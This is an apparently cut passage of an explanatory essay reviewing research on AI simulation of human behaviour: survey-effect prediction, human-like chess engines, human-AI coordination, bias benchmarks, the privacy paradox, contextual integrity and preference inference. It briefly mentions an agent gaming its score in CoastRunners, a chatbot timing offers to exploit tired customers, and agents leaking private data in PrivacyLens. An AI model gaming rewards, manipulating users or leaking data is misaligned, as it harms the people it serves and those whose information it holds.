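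Newer tests use different tasks, so we can't compare their scores directly with those from earlier tests. Zhou and colleagues' SOUL-Index covers 23 tasks, including conversation, role play and working out what someone else believes. Their model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 21.4 million interactions, came first or tied for first on eight of the tasks, more than any single frontier model. On the same index, *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a score of 65.7 for a model with 9 billion parameters, 64.9 for Claude Opus 5 and 58.8 for Zhou and colleagues' model. Training on human behavior can apparently make up for a large difference in model size.

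Predicting individuals remains difficult. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiron, a model trained on questionnaires, personal writing and the published results of experiments. Given some of a person's answers or writing, Chiron predicted withheld answers with an average accuracy of 50.4% across 29 areas of behavior. Frontier models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 39% to 42%.

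### Right on average but still misleading

A simulation can match people's averages exactly and still mislead a researcher. Suppose a message raises average support for a policy from 3.0 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 1.0. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is 0.2 / 1.0 = 0.2. If a simulation gets both averages right but its respondents nearly all answer alike, with a standard deviation of 0.1, its effect size is 0.2 / 0.1 = 2.0.

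By a common rule of thumb, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² people in each group to detect an effect reliably. That is 400 people per group for the real effect and four for the simulated one. A researcher who planned the study from the simulation would almost certainly fail to detect the real effect.

Frontier models make errors of this size. On 25 effects from experiments absent from Chiron's training, Ye and colleagues found that the frontier models' estimates of *d* were off by an average of 1.25 to 3.90, while Chiron's were off by 0.22. Few studies publish each participant's answers, so the researchers trained Chiron on invented participants whose answers match the published averages, standard deviations and effects. This seems to have fixed the spread of answers. But other language models generated the invented answers, which the researchers then adjusted, so Chiron could still be wrong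 about which opinions tend to go together in one person.

Agreement with human results can also be too easy to achieve. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalyzed GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from survey experiments. They counted a prediction as a match if it was within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect, after allowing for uncertainty in both. GPT-4 matched 58 effects. A prediction of zero effect every time would have matched 72, because many of the human effects were tiny.

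GPT-4 showed some ability to predict the treatments' effects. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the real effects, and they matched 16 effects that a constant prediction of zero would have missed. A model that ignored the treatments would be expected to match only one or two such effects. But the headline count of 58 matches is not evidence of this ability.

Shao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5.5 play the participants in two experiments on attitudes to climate change. In one, participants learned that 79% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. Sonnet passed three of the four tests of whether the simulated effect on intentions matched the human one, but always predicting no effect would have passed all four. The information changed human participants' beliefs about what others think by 0.351 standard deviations, but changed simulated participants'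 beliefs by only 0.065. A campaign designer who looked only at intentions would miss this difference and think the simulation had worked.

Researchers can try to set a model's errors directly. In *CoBRA*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2025) first gave four models the same character descriptions and measured how much the framing of a disease problem affected their answers. Economists should be somewhat harder to sway than other people, but DeepSeek-v3's economist was easier to sway than its shopkeeper. Their tool lets a researcher choose an amount of bias, such as 2.6 on a scale from 0 to 4, and adjusts the model until it shows that amount in classic experiments.

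A simulation in which the researcher sets the degree of bias is useful for exploring what would happen if people were that biased. It can't measure how biased people actually are, because the researcher chose the degree of bias. For now, simulated people seem most useful for narrowing down a list of questionnaires or messages before testing them with real people.

### Chess

Chess offers a clear comparison between copying people and playing well, because millions of human games are on record and engines play far better than any person. An engine such as Stockfish searches for the best move. A beginner will lose to it every time and may not understand why. Its makers can weaken it by adding mistakes, but the weakened engine often plays at grandmaster level for ten moves and then gives away its queen for no reason.

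McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues built Maia, a chess engine that tries to play the move a person would play (*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, 2020). They trained nine versions, one for each rating level from 1100 (a casual player) to 1900 (a strong amateur), each on 12 million online games between players at about that level. They left out the look-ahead search that other engines depend on.

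At its best, Maia matched a little over half of people's moves, while Stockfish and Leela, another strong engine, matched no more than about 46%. No engine could match every move, because players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players near the rating it had trained on, whereas even Stockfish's weaker settings match strong players better than weak ones.

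These figures are now out of date. Maia-2, which Tang and colleagues released in 2024, replaced the nine versions with one model that takes both players' ratings into account. Allie, which Zhang and colleagues described the same year in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. It searches further ahead in positions where a person would think longer. Against players rated from 1000 to 2600, Allie's playing strength differed from theirs by an average of only 49 rating points.

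A chess coach needs an engine like Maia to show which mistake a player rated 1500 is likely to make, and one like Stockfish to show what the player should do instead.

### Working with people

A model of human error can also help an AI system that makes few errors of its own, for example when it works with a human partner whose mistakes hurt them both. Such a model is less necessary in chess, where a system that prepares for a perfect opponent is at little risk against a weaker one, because the opponent's mistakes generally help it.

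Suppose two cooks share a kitchen. Plan A earns 20 points if the partner hands over a plate at the right moment, and 2 points otherwise. Plan B earns 15 points whatever the partner does. Plan A is better if the partner always gets the timing right. But if the partner is a person who gets it right 60% of the time, Plan A earns 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 2 = 12.8 points on average, so Plan B is better. A system that has practiced only with copies of itself will still choose Plan A.

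*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested whether AI agents work better with people after training with a model of human behavior. The agents played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two players cook and deliver soup. Some agents trained with copies of themselves, and others with a model that imitated recorded human players. The agents trained with copies scored very well with those copies but much worse with real people. Those trained with the human model generally did better with people.

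The successful agents scored as many points as they could with a partner that made human mistakes, without imitating those mistakes themselves. So we want the practice partner to have a high human-match score and the agent to have a high normative score.

Agents can also learn to cooperate with people without recordings of human play. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse and colleagues trained agents with a varied group of artificial partners, including some that were only half trained and so played badly. Those agents cooperated with people better than agents that had practiced with an imitation of human players. The benefit seems to come from practicing with partners that are imperfect in many ways, even if their errors aren't exactly human.

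### Predicting an error without making it

A good adviser often needs to know which mistake a person is about to make. Patients are more willing to have an operation when told that 90% of patients survive it than when told that 10% die. A medical adviser who knows this can give both figures, but one who is swayed by the wording in the same way will give worse advice.

The experiment by Pilli and Nallur shows how detailed such predictions can be. Before participants made a decision, a chatbot either asked them simple questions or had them keep track of several musicians' pay, concerts and ratings. The harder conversation made some biases stronger. Models given the conversation reproduced this pattern, and GPT-4 models did so better than GPT-5. A banking chatbot could use such a prediction to repeat the options more plainly to a tired customer, or to make its worst offer when the customer is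 least likely to refuse. The model's human-match score would be equally high in both cases.

It helps to ask a model separately for its prediction of the typical human answer (80% in the taxi problem) and for its own answer (41%). SimBench, for example, asked its post-trained models what percentage of people would choose each option. A model can therefore describe a population's errors without making them. It has to reproduce the errors only when it plays a single person, such as a patient or a student, and then the user should know that it is playing a part.

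### Who is likely to be chosen, and who should be?

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish what is likely to happen from what should happen. They wrote 697 scenarios about hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. Each scenario has two candidates with identical qualifications, one from a historically privileged group and one from a marginalized group. They asked models separately who is *likely* to get the better outcome and who *should* get it.

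The researchers' norm is equal treatment, since the qualifications are the same. They measure how much a model's answers change between the two questions:

separation = share of equal answers to "should" − share of equal answers to "likely"

In customer service, Claude Opus 4.6 treated the candidates equally in 100% of its "should" answers and 2% of its "likely" answers, so its separation was 0.98. A model that treats the candidates equally in all of its answers, or in none of them, has a separation of zero.

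In 255 scenarios, including all those on hiring and housing, the "should" question ended with an instruction to select one candidate, so a model could treat the two equally only by declining to choose. The researchers therefore also ran the test without that instruction:

| Model | Average separation | Without the instruction to pick one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
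| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.14 | 0.02 |

GPT-5.5 scored low because it nearly always gave equal answers to the "likely" question, including in all 150 hiring scenarios. Those answers wouldn't help a lawyer who wanted to know where discrimination was likely. They could also be reasonable caution, because nobody can confidently predict which of two identical applicants a particular employer will choose.

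The separation score doesn't settle this, because the researchers didn't check the predictions against real outcomes. In the education scenarios, when Opus 4.6 predicted a difference, it was usually that the marginalized candidate would do better. Predicting the opposite would have raised its score just as much. The score also depends on the prompt's wording. In a smaller test with simpler prompts, removing the word "likely" cut GPT-OSS 120B's separation from 0.51 to 0.06.

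The order of the candidates had a large effect on forced choices. The privileged candidate always came first in the main test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 appeared to favor that candidate in hiring. On a scale from −1 (always the marginalized candidate) to +1 (always the privileged one), its unequal "should" answers averaged +0.68. When the researchers reversed the order, the average was −0.91. We can separate the two influences:

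- Preference for whoever comes first: (0.68 + 0.91) / 2 ≈ 0.80
- Preference between the groups: (0.68 − 0.91) / 2 ≈ −0.11

Sonnet mostly favored the first name on the list and slightly favored the marginalized candidate. All six models showed both tendencies in hiring. An employer using any of them to compare applicants in pairs would need to run every comparison in both orders.

Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that equal treatment is a contested norm. Supporters of affirmative action may think that when two candidates are equally qualified, the job should go to the one from the marginalized group. The philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the worst off could support the same choice. The researchers say their separation score is still meaningful on either view, because it measures only whether a model treats the two questions differently.

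But the score isn't as neutral as that suggests. If a model predicts that an employer will pick the privileged candidate and recommends the other one to compensate, it has clearly distinguished the two questions, but it gets no credit because neither answer treats the candidates equally. Opus 4.6 favored opposite candidates in its two answers in 64 of the 150 hiring scenarios, and none of those reversals added to its separation score.

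## Should a model reproduce the privacy paradox?

Many people say they value their privacy but give personal data away for very little. Researchers call this gap the privacy paradox. It seems that a model has to reproduce the gap to forecast what people will share, but should not reproduce it when managing someone's data. However, researchers disagree about what the gap is and whether it is a mistake, so it isn't obvious what reproducing it would involve.

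### What people say and what they share

In one of the first direct tests, in 2007, Norberg, Horne and Horne asked people which personal details they would be willing to disclose, and later had someone ask them for those details. People disclosed more than they had said they would.

Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, describes many other examples, although he rejects the usual interpretation of them:

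- In a German experiment, people could buy a DVD from either of two online stores. One charged a euro less but required their date of birth and monthly income, while the other required only their year of birth and favorite color. Of the participants, 95% said they were interested in protecting their personal information, but nearly all chose the cheaper store.
- Among people who were highly concerned about companies collecting details such as their name and address, 87.5% had signed up for a loyalty card with their real details.
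- Gmail users rated the automated scanning of their emails 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness. Only about 35% would pay for a version without it, and half of those would pay no more than $15 a year.

The best-known field experiment took place at MIT, during the rollout of digital wallets to thousands of students. Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, report that a small incentive, pizza in exchange for friends' email addresses, sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also randomized the order in which the wallets were listed, which affected which one students adopted, often against their stated preferences about privacy. Giving students more information about the trade-offs didn't make them follow those preferences more closely.

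Studies of the privacy paradox have found different gaps. Norberg and her colleagues found that people share more than they say they will. A 2006 study of Facebook found little or no relation between how concerned people were about privacy and what they put on their profiles. Either finding can be true without the other. Suppose concerned people say they will reveal two details about themselves but reveal five, while unconcerned people say they will reveal five but reveal eight. Both groups share more than they said they would, but the concerned people still share less than the unconcerned people.

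### Is the gap an inconsistency?

Some commentators treat behavior as better evidence than survey answers. They argue that if people sell their data for a euro, it must be worth less than a euro to them.

Solove replies that the surveys ask people how much they care about privacy in general, while in the sales people give particular details to a particular company after guessing what could go wrong. A woman might give a retailer her address for a dollar because she expects only catalogs, but she would not give it to a stalker at that price. The DVD stores had to follow European data protection law, so buyers may have thought it fairly safe to tell them their monthly income. People can also value everyone's right to privacy while making little use of their own.

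Some evidence suggests that people do respond to particular risks. In a study of social media profiles, men's odds of listing a phone number were three times women's, even after the researchers controlled for general privacy concern. This is probably because women expected more unwanted calls.

This argument works well against surveys with broad questions, but less well against Norberg's experiment, where people had said what they would do with the same details. *Is There a Reverse Privacy Paradox?*, by Colnago, Cranor and Acquisti, cites other mismatches of this kind, such as one between people's attitudes to app privacy and the apps they downloaded. Solove accepts that the same person may judge the same risk differently on another day. But if this variation were the whole explanation, people would share less than they intended about as often as they shared more.

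Colnago and her colleagues think the argument is partly about a word. A "paradox" can be a real contradiction or something that only looks like one, and a gap can exist even if we can explain it. The usual explanations are poor information, manipulation and resignation:

- People rarely know what they are agreeing to. In one study that Solove cites, they opened the standard contract terms far less than 1% of the time.
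- Companies can make sharing easy and refusing tedious. They can also choose the default, which most people leave alone.
- People may give up. Nobody can work out how thousands of organizations will combine and analyze their data over many years, so Solove considers resignation a rational response.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* describes an experiment that makes it especially hard to infer the price people put on anonymity from their behavior. People who held a $10 anonymous gift card tended to keep it when offered a traceable $12 card, but people who started with the $12 card also tended to keep theirs. The first group seems to value anonymity at more than $2 and the second at less, so the preference people reveal depends on which card they received.

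*Breaking the Privacy Paradox* challenges another assumption, that people who disclose something give up their expectations of privacy. A customer who tells a pharmacy about an illness may still expect the pharmacy not to tell an advertiser.

Some people show the opposite gap. They say they don't care about privacy but carefully protect it. Colnago and her colleagues mention the US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia, who had seemed to belittle concerns about online privacy. When a law professor had students compile a dossier on him from the internet, including his home address and his wife's personal email address, Scalia accused the professor of "abominably poor judgment".

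To see how common this is, the researchers asked 60 people to list things they did to protect their privacy. They then asked 255 others about ten of these behaviors, and three days later had 73 people respond to 25 general statements about privacy. Most participants reported most of the behaviors, and a majority expressed at least one dismissive view of privacy while also reporting that they protected it. When 49 people were asked to explain such mismatches, some said they had acted for reasons other than privacy.

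That answer weakens the result a little. The researchers took a broad view of privacy, in which closing an office door can count as protecting it, so some of the mismatches may be only an observer's interpretation. But if a model made everyone share more than they said they would, it would still misrepresent people like Scalia.

### Do the benchmarks reward the gap?

The gift card experiment is one of the sources for SP-ABCBench, a set of 30 tests based on 15 studies of people. Four tests compare attitudes, 11 compare behavior, and 15 compare relationships, such as the correlation between people's attitudes to security and their intentions. The researchers gave 12 models invented personal profiles and had them take part in each study. On average, the models scored between 50 and 64 out of 100, and larger and newer models often scored no higher.

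The behavior scores are hard to interpret. Each behavior test compares two versions of a situation, such as a casual quiz and a professional-looking survey with the same sensitive questions. The score depends on *r*, the disclosure rate in one version divided by the rate in the other. If *r* is between 1 and 100, so that the effect goes in the same direction as it did for people,

score = 50 + 50 × ln *r* / ln 100

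A simulation in which the design makes no difference has an *r* of 1 and gets 50 points. If the casual quiz doubles disclosure in the simulation, the score is 57.5, even if that exactly matches the effect in people. A score of 95 requires a ratio of about 63. Because the formula leaves out the size of the human effect, simulations that exaggerate it score higher than those that match it. An average behavior score of about 56 is only slightly better than the score for no effect.

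SP-ABCBench doesn't directly test the gap between stated concern and disclosure. A model can earn points by expressing human levels of concern in the questionnaires and disclosing as people do in the experiments, which would reproduce a gap across the population. But the researchers score the questionnaires and experiments separately, so they don't check whether the simulated people who express concern are the ones who disclose.

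One of the relationship tests penalizes a gap between people's concern and their choices. It is based on a study in which more concerned people saw more risk and were less willing to disclose information. GPT-5 scored 96.71, and one of its simulated participants explained that being very concerned made them less willing to share. GPT-5-Nano scored 17.84, and one of its participants said, "I know I should care about security, but reusing simple passwords is easier," which many real people could also say. The original study measured what people intended to do, so the test is reasonable for intentions but would be a poor guide to what people do when they are in a hurry.

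In another experiment, the researchers told four models to weigh convenience, effort, trust and risk, as people do in everyday decisions. The average behavior score rose by about 3 points, while the average attitude score fell by about 2. Attitude scores fell only for the two Gemini models and rose slightly for the two OpenAI models. One simulated person's rating for being extremely motivated to take every step to protect their accounts fell from 5 out of 5 to 3. The lower rating is probably a more honest description of how people behave, but real people tend to answer such questions more idealistically.

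*PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine models could predict individuals' answers to questions about sharing data. The study used 1,000 people from five earlier studies of privacy and AI. Each model was given a person's demographics, experience with AI and general attitudes to privacy, and then predicted that person's answers to 7 to 10 questions. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the person's answer exactly on a four- or five-point scale, or came within 15 points of it on a scale from 0 to 100.

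The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 40.4% of the time. Giving models information about people's experience and attitudes raised average accuracy by only 3.3 percentage points, to 38.6%. Larger models and longer reasoning had almost no effect on accuracy. These predictions are too inaccurate for deciding what a particular person would share, even allowing for people's own inconsistency.

Knowing someone's attitudes often helped the models less than knowing their experience with AI. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the privacy paradox, since attitudes may not match behavior. The evidence for that explanation is thin, because Gemini 3 Flash was right 38.6% of the time with attitudes alone and 39.3% with experience alone, and attitudes were slightly more useful for Gemma 4 31B. The models may also have used the attitudes badly. Fitting a simple statistical model to the same people's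 answers would help separate these explanations.

PrivacySim scores a model on whether it reproduces the gap for the people who show it and not for others, which seems the right way to score a forecast. But its data on "behavior" also come from questionnaires. In one study, for example, people reported how often they shared details such as their name or phone number with a chatbot, and they may have forgotten or been embarrassed to say.

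A model can also have too large a gap between stated concern and behavior. Cheng and Wang (2025), in *(How) Can LLMs Enhance Privacy Research?*, found that language models often expressed more concern than people did, yet shared more in real scenarios. An evaluator who checked only for a gap would call these models human-like, even though they differed from people on both measures. Cheng and Wang then trained simulated participants to match human data, and report a closer match across several datasets.

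### A score that expects concern to reduce sharing

Chen, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, score the relationship between concern and sharing directly. They point out that someone who cares about privacy may still share health data during an epidemic because they also want to help others. Comparing that choice with privacy concern alone would make it look inconsistent.

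The researchers gave ten models three questionnaires, 100 times each, on privacy concern, willingness to help others, and acceptance of data sharing for public health. The third questionnaire measured whether the model would give up some privacy, whether it approved of privacy losses that had already happened, and whether it would share data in future. For each model, the researchers estimated how concern and helpfulness were each related to these three measures, giving six relationships. Based on earlier research on people, they expected concern to reduce acceptance and helpfulness to increase it.

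Their score is the Value–Action Alignment Rate, or VAAR:

VAAR = −(1/*n*) Σ ln Φ(*aᵢzᵢ*)

Here *n* is the number of relationships, and *zᵢ* is the estimated strength of relationship *i* divided by its standard error. The expected direction, *aᵢ*, is +1 for helpfulness and −1 for concern. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a rough probability that the relationship goes in the expected direction. Despite the word "rate", VAAR is an average loss, so lower is better and a perfect score is zero. For one relationship between concern and sharing, the loss could be:

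| Answers in runs with more concern | *z* | Probability of the expected direction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly less acceptance of sharing | −2 | 0.977 | 0.02 |
| No difference | 0 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| Clearly more acceptance of sharing | 2 | 0.023 | 3.78 |

Scores ranged from 0.111 for GPT-4o to 4.914 for Qwen3-14B. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 had no score because the researchers couldn't estimate the relationships for them. All ten models are now old. Qwen's score depends heavily on the relationship between concern and willingness to share in future, which had a loss of 20.3. Without it, Qwen's score would be about 1.8.

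A model whose sharing didn't depend on its stated concern would get a penalty of 0.69 on each of the three concern relationships. If it did perfectly on the other three, its VAAR would be about 0.35, just outside the range that Chen and colleagues call "strong alignment". If it shared *more* when it expressed more concern, its score could be far worse. VAAR therefore penalizes the kind of gap found in the Facebook study, where concern had no effect on sharing. It doesn't penalize a model for sharing more than it says it will, as long as more concern still goes with less sharing.

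That may be a fair standard for what VAAR measures. The "actions" are answers about whether sharing is acceptable, and people who express more concern do tend to say they accept less sharing. Nobody gave the models a real choice, such as whether to sell their data for a euro.

A bigger problem is that research on people measures the relationship across different individuals, some more concerned than others, while here it is measured across 100 runs of the same model, which differ mainly by chance. It isn't clear that small random changes in one model's answers should follow the same pattern as differences between people. Also, *z* depends on how precisely the researchers estimated a relationship as well as its strength, so a weak but consistent relationship can get an almost perfect score.

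The order of the questionnaires matters too. Before each one, the models received a summary of their earlier answers. GPT-4o scored 0.11 or 0.24 when the questions about sharing came last, and 1.09 or 1.55 when they came first. Its good score may partly result from matching its answers to the summary.

### Contextual integrity

None of these benchmarks is designed to show whether the sharing itself is acceptable. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a normative standard for that. On this theory, a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the social norms of the setting in which people shared the information. To judge a flow, we need to know:

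- who the information is about
- who sends it
- who receives it
- what kind of information it is
- on what terms it passes, such as in confidence or in return for payment

A patient tells a doctor about a drinking problem. It is normally fine for the doctor to tell a specialist who is treating the patient, but not the patient's employer, even though the information is the same. The theory also removes some apparent cases of the paradox. A patient who tells the doctor everything and the employer nothing is following the norms of two settings, and hasn't changed their mind about the value of privacy.

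PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark by Yijia Shao and colleagues, tests whether AI agents follow such norms when they act. The researchers expand a norm about a particular flow of information into a short story, then into a record of an agent working with access to emails, notes or messages. The user makes an ordinary request, such as for a reply to a colleague, and the researchers check whether the agent's final message reveals something it shouldn't.

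GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, even when instructed to protect privacy. They did better when researchers asked them whether a disclosure was acceptable. The models therefore had their own gap between their answers about privacy and their actions. Newer models may leak much less, but these results are a good reason to test what an agent sends as well as how it answers questions about privacy.

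Contextual integrity is difficult to apply because someone has to decide what the norms are. Flemings and Annavaram note that norms for sharing data with AI are still emerging. An evaluator can ask people which flows of information they consider appropriate, but a group may approve of something unjust, such as letting a husband read his wife's messages. And if a bad practice becomes common enough, people may come to expect it. Nissenbaum proposes starting from the established norms and then considering whether a new practice serves the purposes of the setting better. This prevents a company from changing a norm just by ignoring it, but people may still disagree about those purposes.

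### A discount for a contact list

Suppose a shopping app offers customers $5 off for uploading their phone contacts. An AI model could have three different jobs here, and each needs its own score.

**Forecasting users.** The company, or a regulator, wants to know how many people will accept. Suppose researchers ask 100 users in advance and then record what they do:

| What users said | Number of users | Accepted the offer |
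|---|---|---|
| "I would refuse" | 70 | 35 |
| "I would accept" | 30 | 25 |
| **All users** | **100** | **60** |

Of 100 people, 30 said they would accept, but 60 did. A model that relies on their stated intentions would predict 30%, half the actual rate. A human-match score based on recorded choices is the right measure for forecasting, and a good forecaster has to reproduce the gap between stated and actual choices.

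A model shouldn't ignore what people said, however. Of the people who said they would refuse, half accepted, compared with 83% of the others. On log loss, where lower is better, a model that is 99% sure everyone will do as they said scores 1.85. One that gives everyone a 60% chance of accepting scores 0.67. The best of the three gives the two groups 50% and 83% chances and scores 0.62, so it uses what people said without assuming they will do it.

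The forecast could also fail if the offer changes. If some of the 60 accepted because the "no thanks" button was hard to find, fewer people will accept when the company makes it easier to find. The researchers should therefore test the model on several designs, including some it wasn't trained on.

Suppose the model manages one customer's accounts and has to answer the offer for her. The 60% figure is nearly irrelevant because it describes other people. Her own record isn't decisive, since she may have accepted five similar offers because she was busy or thought the companies already had her data. Her general statement that she cares about privacy doesn't settle the matter either because, as Solove argues, someone who cares about privacy might still be happy to share some data with some companies.

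The better standard is what she would choose if she understood the offer, along with any instructions she has given. Suppose the terms allow the company to sell the list, and she would want at least $20 for that. By her own standards, accepting $5 leaves her $15 worse off. An agent that always refuses would also serve her badly. If the company would use the list only to show which friends have the app, she might agree for $1, and refusing the $5 would then cost her $4.

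Evaluators could compute this score by showing users a plain summary of each offer, recording their decisions, and counting how often an agent decides differently. They should report wrong acceptances and wrong refusals separately, because a customer can usually accept an offer later but can't easily get a list back once a company has sold it.

The excuses for human behavior mostly don't apply to the agent. It can read the terms in seconds and doesn't get tired of looking for the option to decline. So if it accepts because most customers do, it copies a choice that many of them made only because reading the terms took too long. But like people, it can't know how other companies will combine the data in ten years. When that matters and the customer's wishes are unclear, the agent should ask her before uploading anything.

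**Protecting the people on the list.** An agent can follow the customer's informed wishes perfectly and still do wrong. Suppose her list has 200 people on it, including a friend who gave her a new number while hiding from a violent former partner. The customer gets all of the $5, which is 2.5 cents per person. She can decide what to do with her own data, but she can't consent for her friend.

Contextual integrity suits this job because it accounts for who the information is about and the terms on which they shared it. The friend gave her number in confidence so that the customer could call her, and selling it to advertisers breaks those terms. An evaluator can count how many people's details an agent shares in violation of such norms, as in PrivacyLens. The evaluator also needs to check that the agent completes legitimate tasks, because an agent that never shares a number would be useless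 for sending flowers. If the customer orders a bouquet for another friend, the agent can normally give the courier that friend's number without sharing the other 199.

A human-match score would be particularly misleading for this job. Many MIT students gave away their friends' email addresses for pizza, so an agent that closely matched them would also give away the contact list.

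## Can a machine learn what is right from what people choose?

The customer with the contact list wanted at least $20 for it. An agent acting for her would have to learn that, and its most plentiful evidence is usually her past choices. Those choices are harder to interpret than they look, even when only her interests are at stake. Moral questions add another difficulty, because what most people choose may be wrong.

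### Revealed, stated and informed preferences

Suppose Nora is on a diet. She says she wants to stop eating cake, and she eats fruit at home but cake at parties. Her AI assistant has to order her dessert for a party. Her revealed preference, inferred from her choices at parties, is for cake. Her stated preference is for fruit. Her informed preference is what she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly, and neither her words nor her behavior is enough to determine it.

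*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) examines the problems with several possible targets for an AI system, including revealed and informed preferences. Revealed preferences are attractive because the system can observe them continuously without asking. But people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. Some want to control other people's private lives or see other people fail. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want little, so a system that gives them only what they choose would preserve the unfairness of their situation. Choices are also poor evidence of what a person would want in situations they have rarely faced, such as emergencies.

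*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough. It points out that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing what it leads to.

Gabriel discusses instructions and intentions rather than stated preferences, but the problems are similar. A system that takes words literally can produce results nobody wanted. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an AI agent trained to maximize its score went around in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Similarly, if Nora says in January that she never wants to see cake again, she probably doesn't want her assistant to cancel her wedding cake in June. A system that acts on what people mean avoids such mistakes, but people can also mean to do something foolish or cruel.

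Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but nobody can observe them directly, so the system needs a theory of which choices were mistakes. Researchers can get closer by informing people and asking again. For example, in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) had people choose between two emails and only then explained what the AI-written one revealed. But someone can know all the facts, reason perfectly about how to get what they want, and still want to hurt themselves or somebody else. Gabriel therefore also considers aiming at a person's well-being. That would rule out helping with self-harm, but it wouldn't be enough for moral questions, since stealing can be in a person's interest.

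### Many explanations for the same choices

Some AI researchers hope to avoid these problems by having a machine work out the preferences behind people's choices. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers from a person's behavior their *reward function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how much they want it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behavior alone can't determine this function.

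Their reason is that behavior depends on two hidden things. One is the reward function, *R*. The other is the *planner*, *p*, which is the person's way of turning wants into actions, including all their biases. Together they produce the *policy*, π, which says what the person does in every situation:

*p*(*R*) = π

The observer sees only π. At least four combinations of planner and reward fit Nora's behavior exactly:

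| What Nora wants | How she chooses | What a helpful assistant would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Cake at parties, fruit at home | She picks what she wants most | Cake at parties, fruit at home |
| Fruit everywhere | She picks what she wants, unless there is cake in front of her | Fruit everywhere |
| Fruit at parties, cake at home | She always picks what she wants *least* | Fruit at parties, cake at home |
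| Nothing in particular | She follows a routine, whatever she wants | Anything |

Watching Nora for longer doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, and that observer still can't tell the explanations apart.

The perfectly mistaken Nora in the table is no accident, because every explanation has an opposite that fits equally well. Suppose cake at a party is worth 1 to Nora and fruit is worth 0. If she picks the highest number, she takes the cake. If we change the 1 to −1 and have her pick the lowest number, she still takes the cake. In general, we can define a reversed planner by −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*), and then

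−*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π

Scientists usually handle this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds only a couple of minus signs, so the opposite explanation is about as simple as the original.

They also argue that the explanation most of us would accept is probably not among the simplest. A program for the tempted dieter has to specify what tempts her and how strongly, while a program for the creature of habit only has to list what she does. This part of the argument is a conjecture. The result about opposites is firmer, although it assumes a reasonable programming language, in which reversing a sign takes little code. We could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but we would need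 to know the right explanation first.

It is implausible that Nora always does what she wants least, but the explanations people actually give raise the same problem. She may want fruit and give in to the temptation of cake at parties. Or she may want cake and avoid it at home because of other people's ideas about weight. These explanations disagree about whether her mistake is eating cake at parties or avoiding it at home.

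In practice, researchers often assume that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they usually choose what they want and make random slips. On this assumption, the probability of a choice is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If Nora takes cake at 80% of parties and fruit at 20%, cake is worth more to her by

ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39

The method treats choosing fruit as a mistake. But if the person is trying to diet, the 20% of the time she chose fruit may be when she managed to do what she wanted. Random mistakes average out over time, but a consistent temptation produces the same pattern of choices as a preference.

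Knowing how a person reached a decision would sometimes help us work out what they want. In an example from the paper, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think his cards are better because he is playing confidently. We could tell which she wants if we knew whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's manner, but then we would have to know which activity in her brain represents the cards.

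None of this rules out knowing what other people want. We judge it every day, and we often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observing behavior, and that a machine will need some of them too.

### Can we trust regret?

They call these *normative assumptions* because each concerns what counts as a sensible choice. The blog post *Normative assumptions* discusses the assumption that people are right when they say they regret something.

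Suppose Nora says after every party that she shouldn't have eaten the cake, and never says anything similar about fruit. Her remarks alone are only more behavior, since a woman who always does the opposite of what she wants might also say the opposite of what she means. But if we assume that her regret is accurate, we can rule out most of the explanations in the table. A Nora who wanted the cake would have nothing to regret, and neither would one who wanted nothing in particular. A Nora who always did the opposite of what she wanted would regret the fruit as well. That leaves the tempted dieter, the explanation most of her friends would give.

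Regret can also give a better answer than either her words or her choices. Suppose the assistant has records of 20 parties:

| What Nora ate | Parties | Parties she regretted |
|---|---|---|
| One slice | 12 | 1 |
| Two or more slices | 8 | 7 |

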